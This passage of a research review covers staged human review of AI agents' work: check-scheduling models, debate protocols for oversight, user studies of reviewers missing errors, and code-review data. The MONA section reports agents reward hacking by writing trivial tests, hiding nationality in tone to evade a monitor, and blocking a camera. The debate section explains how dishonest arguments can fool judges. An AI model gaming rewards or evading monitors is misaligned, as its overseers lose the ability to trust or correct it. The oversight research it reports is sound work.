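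- the time to confirm the work at step *j*
- the probability that steps *i* + 1 to *j* are all correct, times B[*j*]
- for each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, the probability that *m* is the first wrong step, times the cost of that error

Handling an error at step *m* takes the time needed to inspect each step from *i* + 1 to *m*, explain the correction, and redo steps *m* to *j*, plus B[*m* − 1], because the work resumes from the last correct step. An algorithm fills in these values backward from the end of the task and records the best next check for each starting point. The time to explain a correction does not affect which check is best, for the same reason as in the simpler formula.

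Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps whose success probabilities are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. Confirming, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. An agent starting at step 1 should stop for a check after step 2, and an agent starting at step 3 should run to the end. If the user finds that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong, the agent resumes at step 2 and the next check comes after step 3. Solving the recurrence gives this schedule an expected time of about 7.5 units, excluding time spent explaining corrections, compared with 9.0 for checking after every step and 9.7 for checking only at the end.

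The model gives results much like the formula's. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule has a check at nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each succeeds 99% of the time. Checks cluster around unreliable steps, and they are further apart when confirming takes longer or when diagnosing and redoing take less time. The problem has the same form after a successful check as before it, so a long task made of equally reliable steps would need checks at roughly regular intervals, and the total would again grow linearly.

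Zhou and colleagues also simulated schedules that placed checks at random, with 5,000 runs for each. Times were longest with very few or very many checks. Their own schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which used the same number of checks, so most of the benefit comes from getting the number about right. The simulations rest on the same assumptions as the schedule, so they cannot show whether those assumptions hold for real users. The researchers examined that separately in an experiment with 48 people.

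One assumption is that users wait while the agent redoes its work, so the time this takes counts as theirs. This fits tasks that take minutes. A reviewer who leaves an agent running overnight loses little time when it repeats work, so under this model the checks should be further apart.

The model also depends on a clear difference between right and wrong, which the eight participants did not always have. An agent might book a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and no check could settle whether that was an error. Some participants also departed from the cycle. An experienced player of the cooking game *Overcooked* went straight to the suspect step instead of reviewing from the start, and people fixed small mistakes themselves when these would not affect later steps. Early checks are worth less in such cases, because their benefit comes from stopping errors before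 they spread and avoiding long searches for their source.

The strongest assumption is that a check always reveals whether the work is correct. If a reviewer accepted the bicycle company's loader with its zeros, the model would count the loader as correct and exclude it from every later search. The model also cannot represent integration errors.

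## Formal arguments: whether approved stages add up to an approved whole

The cost models leave out integration errors. Whether sound parts make a sound whole is partly a question of logic, and AI oversight researchers have proved some results about it.

### When checking the parts checks the whole

A computation of 1,000 steps is correct if its first 500 steps and its last 500 steps are correct. Halving each part repeatedly reduces the question to single steps, so checking every step checks the whole. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the natural way to break down a long proof. This method works because the record of the computation contains everything one step passes to another.

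Deliverables rarely come with such a record. For them, the argument holds only if each part's specification covers everything the other parts rely on. The bicycle company's two parts clashed because the loader's specification didn't define what a zero means. If it had required a zero to mean a working station with no rentals, a review of the loader could have caught the fault as an ordinary error. But people often discover what one part relies on in another only when they put the two together.

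### How small error rates add up

Suppose a task has ten stages and each is right with probability 0.99 after review. If faults are independent, all ten are right 90% of the time. If each of the nine handoffs between neighboring stages is right with probability 0.995, the chance that everything is right falls to 86%. If any two stages can conflict, there are 45 pairs instead of nine handoffs, and the chance falls to 72%. The table extends these assumed rates to longer tasks.

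| Stages | All stages right | Stages and neighboring handoffs right | Stages and all pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| 20 | 82% | 74% | 32% |
| 40 | 67% | 55% | 1% |

Real faults tend to cluster in the same difficult tasks, so these figures are somewhat pessimistic. With ten stages and 45 pairs, the chance that the whole is sound could range from about 68% to 99%, depending on how strongly the faults cluster.

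Each new stage can conflict with every earlier one, so *n* stages have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to check, and the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of stages. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each pair, ten stages would take just under four hours of interface review and 40 stages would take 65 hours, about 17 times as much review for a task four times as long.

Checking only neighboring handoffs avoids that growth, but the reviews must still become more reliable as tasks get longer. For a 90% chance that the whole is sound, the fault rate per stage or handoff can be at most about 1 in 180 for a ten-stage task and 1 in 750 for a 40-stage task.

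A company can also write one shared description of the data and check each stage against it. Ten stages then need ten checks, instead of the 45 needed to compare every pair. This works only if the description is complete and someone makes sure every stage follows it.

### The loss of Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA had a written description of this kind for Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite that it lost on 23 September 1999. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the spacecraft fired small thrusters to get rid of momentum that built up in its flywheels, and each firing nudged it off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each nudge in pound-seconds, but the navigators' software treated the figures as newton-seconds and so underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.45. The navigators had planned for the spacecraft to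 pass 226 kilometers above Mars at its closest point. After nine months of these errors, it came within 57 kilometers, according to later calculations, and it could not survive below 80.

The interface specification required newton-seconds, the unit the navigators relied on, but the program did not follow it. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software end to end. The people who navigated the spacecraft in flight had not taken part in the preliminary or critical design reviews.

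The error grew worse because engineers dropped a planned daily flip of the spacecraft and nobody told the navigators. The flip would have cancelled the momentum that sunlight built up on the lopsided solar panel. Without it, the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, and every firing added to the error. A reviewer who compared the parts two at a time could have found the wrong unit, but would have had to consider all three together to see how much damage it would do. In a task with ten stages, a reviewer would have 120 groups of three to check.

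### Arguments with no visibly wrong step

The navigators had a warning. They estimated the path in three ways, and the estimates that used only Doppler data, which measure speed along the line to Earth, consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the others did. The navigators knew the estimates disagreed but did not find out why.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest arguer can create this problem on purpose. They were testing debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and split it into smaller questions until they reach one a human judge can settle. In these tests, people played the debaters.

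The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has publicly identified. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by picking a number X and arguing that there are none below X and none above it. The honest debater can run a test that proves the number is not prime, so at least one of the two claims must be false. But reliably saying which is false would amount to factoring the number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If the debate moves on to smaller and smaller ranges, a judge who checks one will almost always find the claim true, because nearly every range contains no factor.

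Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to fool a judge, but they worried that they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying. To build one, a debater chooses many plausible subclaims, each of which is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. A wrong answer eventually has enough false subclaims behind it to look well supported, and neither debater knows which ones are false. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws.

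An agent can produce work like this without being dishonest, and a reviewer who checks only a sample will probably miss a single fatal decision. The RSA example also suggests a remedy, which is to test the whole, since testing the whole number works where checking the ranges fails. For the bicycle tool, that would mean a full run on a week with outages. Some deliverables, such as advice on where to open new stations, can't be tested this way.

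### Debate over a complete record

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers another reply. One AI system carries out the task and records every step, including those that depend on human judgment. A second system looks for a mistake and points to it, and a person judges only that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of human judgments then stays constant however long the task is. For a task of *T* steps, an honest system needs computing time proportional to about *T* log *T*, slightly more than doing the task takes, and it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

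The argument also covers questions on which people disagree. Suppose an AI system reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out one study as flawed. It must estimate how likely a person is to agree with leaving the study out, say 75%. If a second system objects, human raters vote, and the first system wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

In this version, the number of judgments is proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to shifts in the individual judgments. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than *K* points. Human effort stays constant only if *K* does. If *K* grows as fast as the square root of the task's length, the method no longer saves any judgments. Even with *K* = 1, the published protocol requires about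 20 million judgments of the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are usually larger than necessary, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, but the theorem does not prove that a few judgments are enough.

The main assumption is that the complete record exists and that a person could have judged the work by reading all of it. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, such a record can be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's reasoning is short. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) explores similar protocols for tasks that depend on outside judgments, using one AI system instead of two.

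### Debate with estimates

In prover-estimator debate, the subject of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, a prover system splits its claim into subclaims, and an estimator system estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether that estimate is too high or too low, and splits the subclaim in turn. The method does not need a complete record, and a person judges only the small claim at the end.

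If one of the prover's 20 subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a 5% chance of being false without finding the flaw. The prover earns points only by spotting clearly wrong estimates, and it cannot find any here.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover that is often wrong, there is an estimator with moderately more computing power that keeps the prover's average score low. An honest prover can score well if it knows the answer to every subclaim and its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, when each subclaim has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a *ρε* chance of changing. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that most studies support the drug has a *ρ* of 4.

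Each debate uses one human judgment, but training needs roughly *ρ* raised to the power *d* debates to give a useful signal, where *d* is the number of times the debaters split the claim. If they split each claim into four subclaims, a task four times as long needs one more split. If *ρ* is 2, the number of debates doubles, so human effort grows more slowly than the task.

That saving disappears when the whole is right only if every part is right. Under the paper's definition, *ρ* then equals the number of subclaims, so *ρ* is 4 and a task four times as long needs four times as many debates. The ten-stage example is this kind of task. The result is more useful for work in which several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, such as code with overlapping tests. The protocol rejects a correct answer if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable.

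The computation the estimator needs also grows eightfold with each extra subclaim per split, so the method suits only small splits. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and proving that a suitable estimator exists does not show that training will produce one. The original 2025 proof contained an error in the definition of stability, which three of its authors found and corrected in a 2026 version.

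### Approving steps without waiting for the outcome

AI developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward. If the reward is imperfect, the agent may learn to take an early step that looks harmless and a later step that exploits it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking when the exploit requires at least two steps. Reviewing each step separately can miss it, just as it can miss an integration error.

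Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains it on the rewards that follow throughout the task. The approval reflects how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, and the overseer must not base it on how things turned out. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the agent's incentive to influence later states and rewards, though the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

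They compared the two methods in three test environments, with the same feedback for both.

| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write code that passes them | Wrote trivial tests and poor code, and earned a high measured reward | Earned less measured reward and wrote better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewrite | Conveyed nationality through the tone of the rewrite, which a monitor did not notice | Made decisions that did not depend on nationality |
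| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches for it | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The first two environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had only two steps. The third was a simple grid with a longer sequence of moves. In the coding task, the researchers had told the model to program badly to leave room for improvement in training, which makes the size of the gain hard to interpret.

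Reward hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its result as the approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring. Because MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as code that prints the answers the tests expect, they advise making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately. Unlike the cost formula, this rule bases the review interval on what a reviewer can understand.

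The overseer must also approve a great many steps during training, which is practical only if a model can do this instead of a person. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tested this in the box-pushing environment. Using the original researchers' published data, it confirmed that ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases, while MONA with perfect approval led to none. With the best learned overseer, the agent still did not cheat, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, versus 99.9% with perfect approval. These were small pilot runs, and longer training might narrow the gap.

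### Applying the results to real deliverables

The debate theorems use human judgment as the standard of truth. If the bicycle company's reviewer also thinks that zeros are a sensible way to fill gaps, an honest debater has no other standard to appeal to. The 2023 paper allows for judgments that vary at random, but leaves open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions. The theorems also cover only answers that are either right or wrong, so they do not apply to code that works today but becomes harder to change with each new stage.

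Most of the results describe how a developer could reward AI systems for correct answers during training using few human judgments, whereas a reviewer at a gate has one deliverable to accept or reject. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe how their debate would run after training. The second system still looks for mistakes, but no person takes part, and users trust the answer unless the second system objects. A company could add a person to settle objections at each gate, but the theorem assumes that the second system reliably finds mistakes.

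The composition argument applies more directly, although no company knows its equivalents of 0.99 and 0.995 in advance. A company could estimate them by recording every fault that appears after approval and whether it lay within one part or between parts. If most lie between parts, reviewing each part more carefully will not help much, and the reviewer's time is better spent on the shared specification and on tests of the assembled tool.

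## Controlled experiments with people reviewing work in stages

The cost formulas and the composition argument both depend on how long a review takes and how likely the reviewer is to notice a mistake. Researchers can measure both by giving people work that contains known mistakes, and recent experiments have done this with AI agents on tasks that take minutes. Checking at intermediate points shortened tasks, mainly when the agent went wrong early. But people who reviewed an agent's work missed roughly half of its less obvious mistakes, often without doubting their own judgment.

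### Checkpoints compared with one check at the end

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedules from their model on 48 people from a university community, most of whom used language models at least weekly. The participants supervised a simulated agent with a fixed speed and planted mistakes, so that the results would not depend on luck. The agent filled an online shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12, or cooked a dish in *Overcooked* in 16. The mistakes copied real agents' failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock.

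Each participant did each kind of task twice with different content, once stopping at the checkpoints the model had chosen and once checking only at the end. The agent made its mistake at the same point both times. Participants who saw something wrong marked the first bad step, and the agent redid the work from there. Each participant also did one trial without a mistake, so they couldn't assume there always was one.

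Tasks took 228.86 seconds on average with checkpoints and 264.70 seconds with a single check at the end, a reduction of 13.5%. Checkpoints reduced the time by 17% for shopping, 7% for image editing and 16% for the game. The timing of the agent's mistake mattered more than the kind of task. Checkpoints cut the total time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late. They help most with early mistakes because these spoil nearly all the later work, whereas a final check finds a late mistake almost as soon as a checkpoint would.

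Most of the time saved came from the agent running for less time. Across both schedules, the agent's running time made up 78% of a task, confirming the work 13%, and searching for the mistake 9%. Checkpoints reduced the agent's work by 22% and the search by 17%, but participants spent more time confirming. If the 22% applies to all of the agent's running time, the agent ran for about 48 seconds less per task, while the participant spent about 4 seconds less searching and 16 seconds more confirming. The participant's own work would then have risen by about 12 seconds, or a quarter. Checkpoints would therefore have saved time for someone who waited while the agent ran, but a reviewer who did other work during the run would have spent more time on the task than without checkpoints.

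The average also covers only trials with a mistake. At the error rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and in those runs checkpoints can only add time. If they add the same 16 seconds, the average saving over all runs falls from 36 seconds to about 19. In one respect, though, the design understates the saving, because when every step is equally risky, the first mistake is more likely to come early than late, and checkpoints help most with early mistakes.

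Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred checkpoints and 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 77% disagreed that checkpoints disrupted the flow of the task. Several described feeling lost when they discovered a mistake only at the end, although searching for it took little of their time. Participants wanted fewer checks on tasks they considered simple, such as shopping, even though the shopping task had the least reliable steps.

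The published results cover time and preferences but not how often participants overlooked a mistake. In the earlier study of eight people using real agents, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those five, they saw that the outcome was wrong but could not find where the error had started, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

### Approving the plan first

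*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) partially tests GitLab's advice to put the main review before the work starts. Its 248 participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a television repair, changing an alarm, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then turned each main step into one action.

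The experiment independently varied whether participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out, by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, and whether they could approve, correct or replace each action. Participants who could not review actions received the result without being consulted during the work. The four conditions were therefore plan editing alone, action review alone, both, and neither.

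After seeing a plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. Experts had rated the plans from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a participant's judgment as correct if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower.

Taking part in planning and execution helped people repair flawed plans, fix execution errors and get better results, but it did not make their trust in the agent more accurate. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans led participants to trust the agent when it was wrong. Involvement also raised mental workload, lowered people's confidence in their decisions and, on some tasks, made the plan worse.

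These results support requiring approval of the plan as a way to improve it. They give less support to the second half of GitLab's advice, which is to review more lightly afterward. That depends on the reviewer knowing whether the approved plan is sound, and someone can correct two steps of a plan and still be wrong about the others.

The tasks make the result hard to generalize. The three tasks that people in a pilot study had rated riskiest all began with flawed plans, and the three low-risk tasks all began with correct ones, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a flawed plan from the effect of high stakes. Some of the flaws were also specific to the software. For example, a step that combined two actions counted as a flaw because the agent might carry out only one of them. Today's agents write better plans, which leaves fewer errors to repair but may make the remaining ones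 harder to notice.

### What helps a person judge finished work

At a checkpoint, a reviewer usually sees a record of work that has already finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people judge such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that operates a web browser for its user. It shows its plan for approval, lists each action with screenshots, and asks before doing anything irreversible.

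In the opening study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to add a pizza to an online order, collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and retry, but one of nine completed attempts at the pizza order was still wrong, as were five of ten at the recipes and ten of twelve at the aquarium question. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

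Some participants had doubts but did not act on them. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust the answer anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough, which may have been a reasonable choice. People also changed their minds about what they wanted once they saw partial results, so the initial specification no longer described a correct outcome.

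The researchers then tested three kinds of summary, with the full record still available. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a checklist of the answer's requirements followed by the agent's assumptions. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the opening study.

| Summary | Correct judgments on wrong answers | Correct judgments on right answers | Average time |
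|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with linked evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist and assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart encourages this judgment because it shows a sound sequence of steps but not how well the agent performed each one. This is a reason to have agents list their assumptions at milestone reviews instead of narrating their work. The evidence is suggestive at best, since each summary came with different questions and some may have been easier than others.

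The final study was a controlled comparison in which 12 new participants judged answers from an agent running on GPT-5. Each person judged four answers in the original interface and four in a new one, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. The new interface combined the checklist and assumptions with highlighted passages in the record, and participants could click from any item to the evidence for it. They had about five minutes per answer.

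Participants judged 72.92% of the answers correctly in the original interface and 77.08% in the new one, a difference of two judgments out of 48. According to the published averages, they found 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each interface. The whole gain came from right answers, since they wrongly rejected two in the original interface and none in the new one.

The new interface may have helped participants work faster. Those who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with it and 271 with the old one, although with so few people the results are also consistent with no difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in the new interface, rating their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 in the old one.

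One likely reason is that the researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed a green check mark. Evidence packets at a real gate have the same weakness if the agent fills them in without an independent check. The studies also used questions with one right answer, and many participants searched the web themselves. A reviewer of the bicycle company's demand estimates would have no answer to look up.

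### Passing tests and hidden defects

Software teams often accept a component once its automatic tests pass. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) examined what people do at that point. All 36 participants could program in Python, and most rated themselves intermediate. Each used a coding agent to complete six short tasks, such as merging overlapping class times or totaling a gym member's charges. The agent wrote the code, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it on examples, or question the agent before handing it over.

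The researchers controlled the quality of the agent's first attempt. In a third of the tasks the code was correct. In another third it failed the required checks and included a comment explaining the problem. In the final third it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. Participants knew from the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. The rate was lowest for the class times (1 of 12), where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes, and highest for the gym charges (9 of 12), where it ignored refunds. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

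Mitchell and colleagues described developers who treat passing tests as proof that code is correct. Participants here relied on the required checks alone in only 6 of the 71 tasks, and most oversight broke down later.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
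| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

In two other tasks, participants fixed the defect without a targeted check. The biggest loss came at the second stage, where participants in 23 tasks checked only in a general way, by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In the gym charges task, a test with a cancelled charge would pass, but a charge followed by an equal refund wrongly left a nonzero balance. The bicycle company's reviewer makes the same kind of mistake by testing the demand estimator on a week without outages.

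Time spent was a better sign of success than confidence was. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Part of the difference is time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped the others. Successful participants also spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for the others. A company that judged its reviewers by clicks or comments could easily mistake careful reading for idleness.

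Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience of delegating work to agents made no detectable difference.

Reviewers may also improve when they learn what they missed. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Participants did extra checks about as often as before, but aimed them better. Because there was no comparison group without feedback, practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants' confidence in code with an unresolved defect stayed high, at 4.12 out of 5 before the feedback and 3.94 after.

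Participants seemed to pay closer attention only briefly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with failing checks, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this result as suggestive because the second group had only six people. One of the 12 AI users they had interviewed beforehand described a similar pattern, checking the system closely at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing well. In a well-run project, reviewers would see sound work at most gates, which is the condition under which attention faded.

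### Putting the results into the cost model

These experiments do not show whether people catch more or fewer mistakes when they review the same work in stages. The experiment that compared staged review with end-only review measured time, and the experiments that counted missed mistakes did not compare review schedules. Their detection rates can still replace the cost model's illustrative assumption that each review catches half the errors.

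Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a rate of 54% for wrong answers, close to that assumption. The 39% rate for silent defects is worse. With that rate and the same illustrative values as before, the formula gives a best review interval of about 7 hours instead of 14, and a 40-hour task takes 5.7 reviewer-hours instead of 2.8.

Even that may be optimistic, because the formula assumes every later review has a fresh chance to catch what an earlier one missed. People who missed a defect were usually sure there was none, so they have little reason to look again. A different reviewer would be a better second check, but would help little with some defects. If one person in 12 finds the error in the class times, at least one of two people working independently would find it about one time in six.

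The experiments also had different effects on confidence. People who read a neat checklist became more confident in their wrong answers, while people who had to edit plans and approve actions became less confident in their decisions, though the two groups did very different tasks. He and colleagues count the lower confidence as a drawback of involvement, along with the extra workload. Lower confidence might help a reviewer at a gate if it prompts another look, but nobody has tested this directly.

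### What tasks of a few minutes leave out

None of these experiments can show how review time grows with the length of a task, because none varied the length of otherwise similar work. The three tasks in Zhou and colleagues' experiment had 8, 12 and 16 steps, and checkpoints saved 48, 17 and 49 seconds respectively, which shows no trend. The tasks also differed in content, pace and the reliability of each step. An experiment testing whether review time grows more slowly than task length would have to give people short and long versions of the same project and record all the time they spent on each.

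The experiments also didn't test memory over days. Participants judged work minutes after reading the request, while the bicycle company's reviewer reaches the charts on Thursday and has to remember what the loader did on Tuesday. The closest evidence comes from the people who ran three browser tasks at once, who found it tiring to return to a long record. One said it was hard to go back to a point they had missed. Reviewers in real projects can keep notes and consult colleagues, but nobody has measured how much this helps.

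Mistakes were also unusually common. The agent went wrong in six of every seven of Zhou and colleagues' trials, two thirds of the programming tasks, and half of the answers in the final browser study. At the cost model's assumed rate of one error per 50 hours, only about one daily deliverable in seven would contain an error. People who rarely find errors may look less carefully, which would make the laboratory detection rates too high. The rates could also be too low, because people who have to use the finished tool have more reason to be thorough. One programmer said the tasks had felt low-stakes and not worth much effort.

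The largest omission is the integration error, since no participant accepted several parts separately and then saw what happened when the agent combined them. One of the silent defects was close to an integration error. The agent's code merged class labels correctly, treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same, and then undid the merge in its final sorting step. Each step looks sensible when read separately, and 6 of the 12 people who had this task fixed the defect. They could see both steps in one short function, whereas the bicycle company's reviewer sees the loader and the estimator a day apart.

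## Field studies of code review in small increments

The tasks in those experiments took minutes, and nobody had to maintain the results. Software teams keep records of reviews on projects that last for years. On most teams, a developer splits a job into small changes and submits each one as a pull request, a proposal to add or alter specific lines in the shared code. Automatic tests run on the change, a colleague reads it, and the developer merges it once the colleague approves. Each pull request is a gate because the reviewer can refuse it, and the size of the change sets the review interval.

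### From inspection meetings to 24-line changes

Code review was much more laborious at first. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) describes a method that IBM used on large programs. Four people, usually a moderator, the designer, the programmer and a tester, studied the material alone and then met to go through every piece of logic. They looked only for errors and left the fixes for later. They covered about 150 lines of code an hour, in sessions of two hours at most, because people found fewer errors after that. One complete inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 person-hours.

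The insurer Aetna tried the method on a program of 4,439 statements. Two programmers wrote it in 46.5 programmer-days, including the inspection meetings, while the company's estimating software had predicted 62. Inspections found 82% of the errors discovered by the end of the program's first six months of use. This is only one program compared with a forecast, but it explains why the idea spread. Fagan also argued that an error takes 10 to 100 times more programmer time to fix if people find it late, which is the usual argument for any early review.

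By the 2010s, most companies had dropped code review meetings. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 9 million changes reviewed at Google between 2014 and 2016. The median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer. Developers typically waited less than an hour for a first response on small changes and about five hours on very large ones. Across all changes, reviews usually ended within four hours. The median developer spent 2.6 hours a week reviewing other people's changes. Earlier research had found median times to approval of 15 to 20 hours at Microsoft and a median change of 263 lines at Lucent.

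One of Google's first employees told the researchers that the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to catch bugs. Of 44 developers who answered a survey about a recent change, only two said that the reviewer's comments had found a bug.

### Change size, review time and defects

Reviewers seem to give each file less attention when a change is large. In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) analyzed 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%, so going from two files to ten roughly halves them. They also cite an experiment in which 106 people reviewed code and were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last.

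Rahman and colleagues found the lowest rate of latent bugs in pull requests of about ten files. The rate was higher in very large pull requests and also in very small ones, perhaps because a reviewer who sees only two files lacks the context to judge them. The study counted a file as having a latent bug if a later bug fix involved it, which is a crude measure because well over half of all files met that definition. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a fix later.

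Evidence that small code changes merge faster is mixed, despite the advice to make them. In *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) found no relationship between size and the time from submission to merging in 845,316 pull requests from 100 popular projects. The result held in 401,790 reviews on two other platforms. Some earlier studies had found that shorter changes finished sooner. Time to merge includes waiting, so these results don't measure how long reviewers worked.

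All these comparisons are biased because developers choose the size of their changes. A small change often comes from an easy job, which is quick to review and unlikely to go wrong however it is divided. The bias can also run the other way, since a two-line repair to a fragile file is small, but the file may well need another repair next month. A company needs to know what would happen if it split the same hard job into more pieces, and records of finished changes cannot show this. Experiments can, but *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that when Porter and colleagues varied the inspection process, the number of defects found hardly changed, and the reviewers' expertise was the best predictor.

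### A company that doubled its output

AI tools have since changed how much code reaches reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers compared the change in each developer's monthly output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

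Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level in the tenth month after the announcement. Part of that rise reflects company-wide trends, and the study's preferred estimate for AI alone is 1.46 times. Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
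| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

If those shares apply to the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, while the number that a reviewer commented on rose by about two thirds. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. Human review therefore grew more slowly than the work, as sublinear oversight requires, but largely because people looked at a smaller share of the work.

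He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they consider essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once review has become more lenient. People also reverse a change only when something visibly breaks, so a rule that turns missing trip records into zeros could stay in place for years. These figures would not show a gradual decline in code quality over many accepted changes.

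More worryingly, bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests in the same model. The researchers could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones, although developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. Developers also chose when to start using AI, which makes the size of the effect uncertain.

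### Agent-written changes in open source

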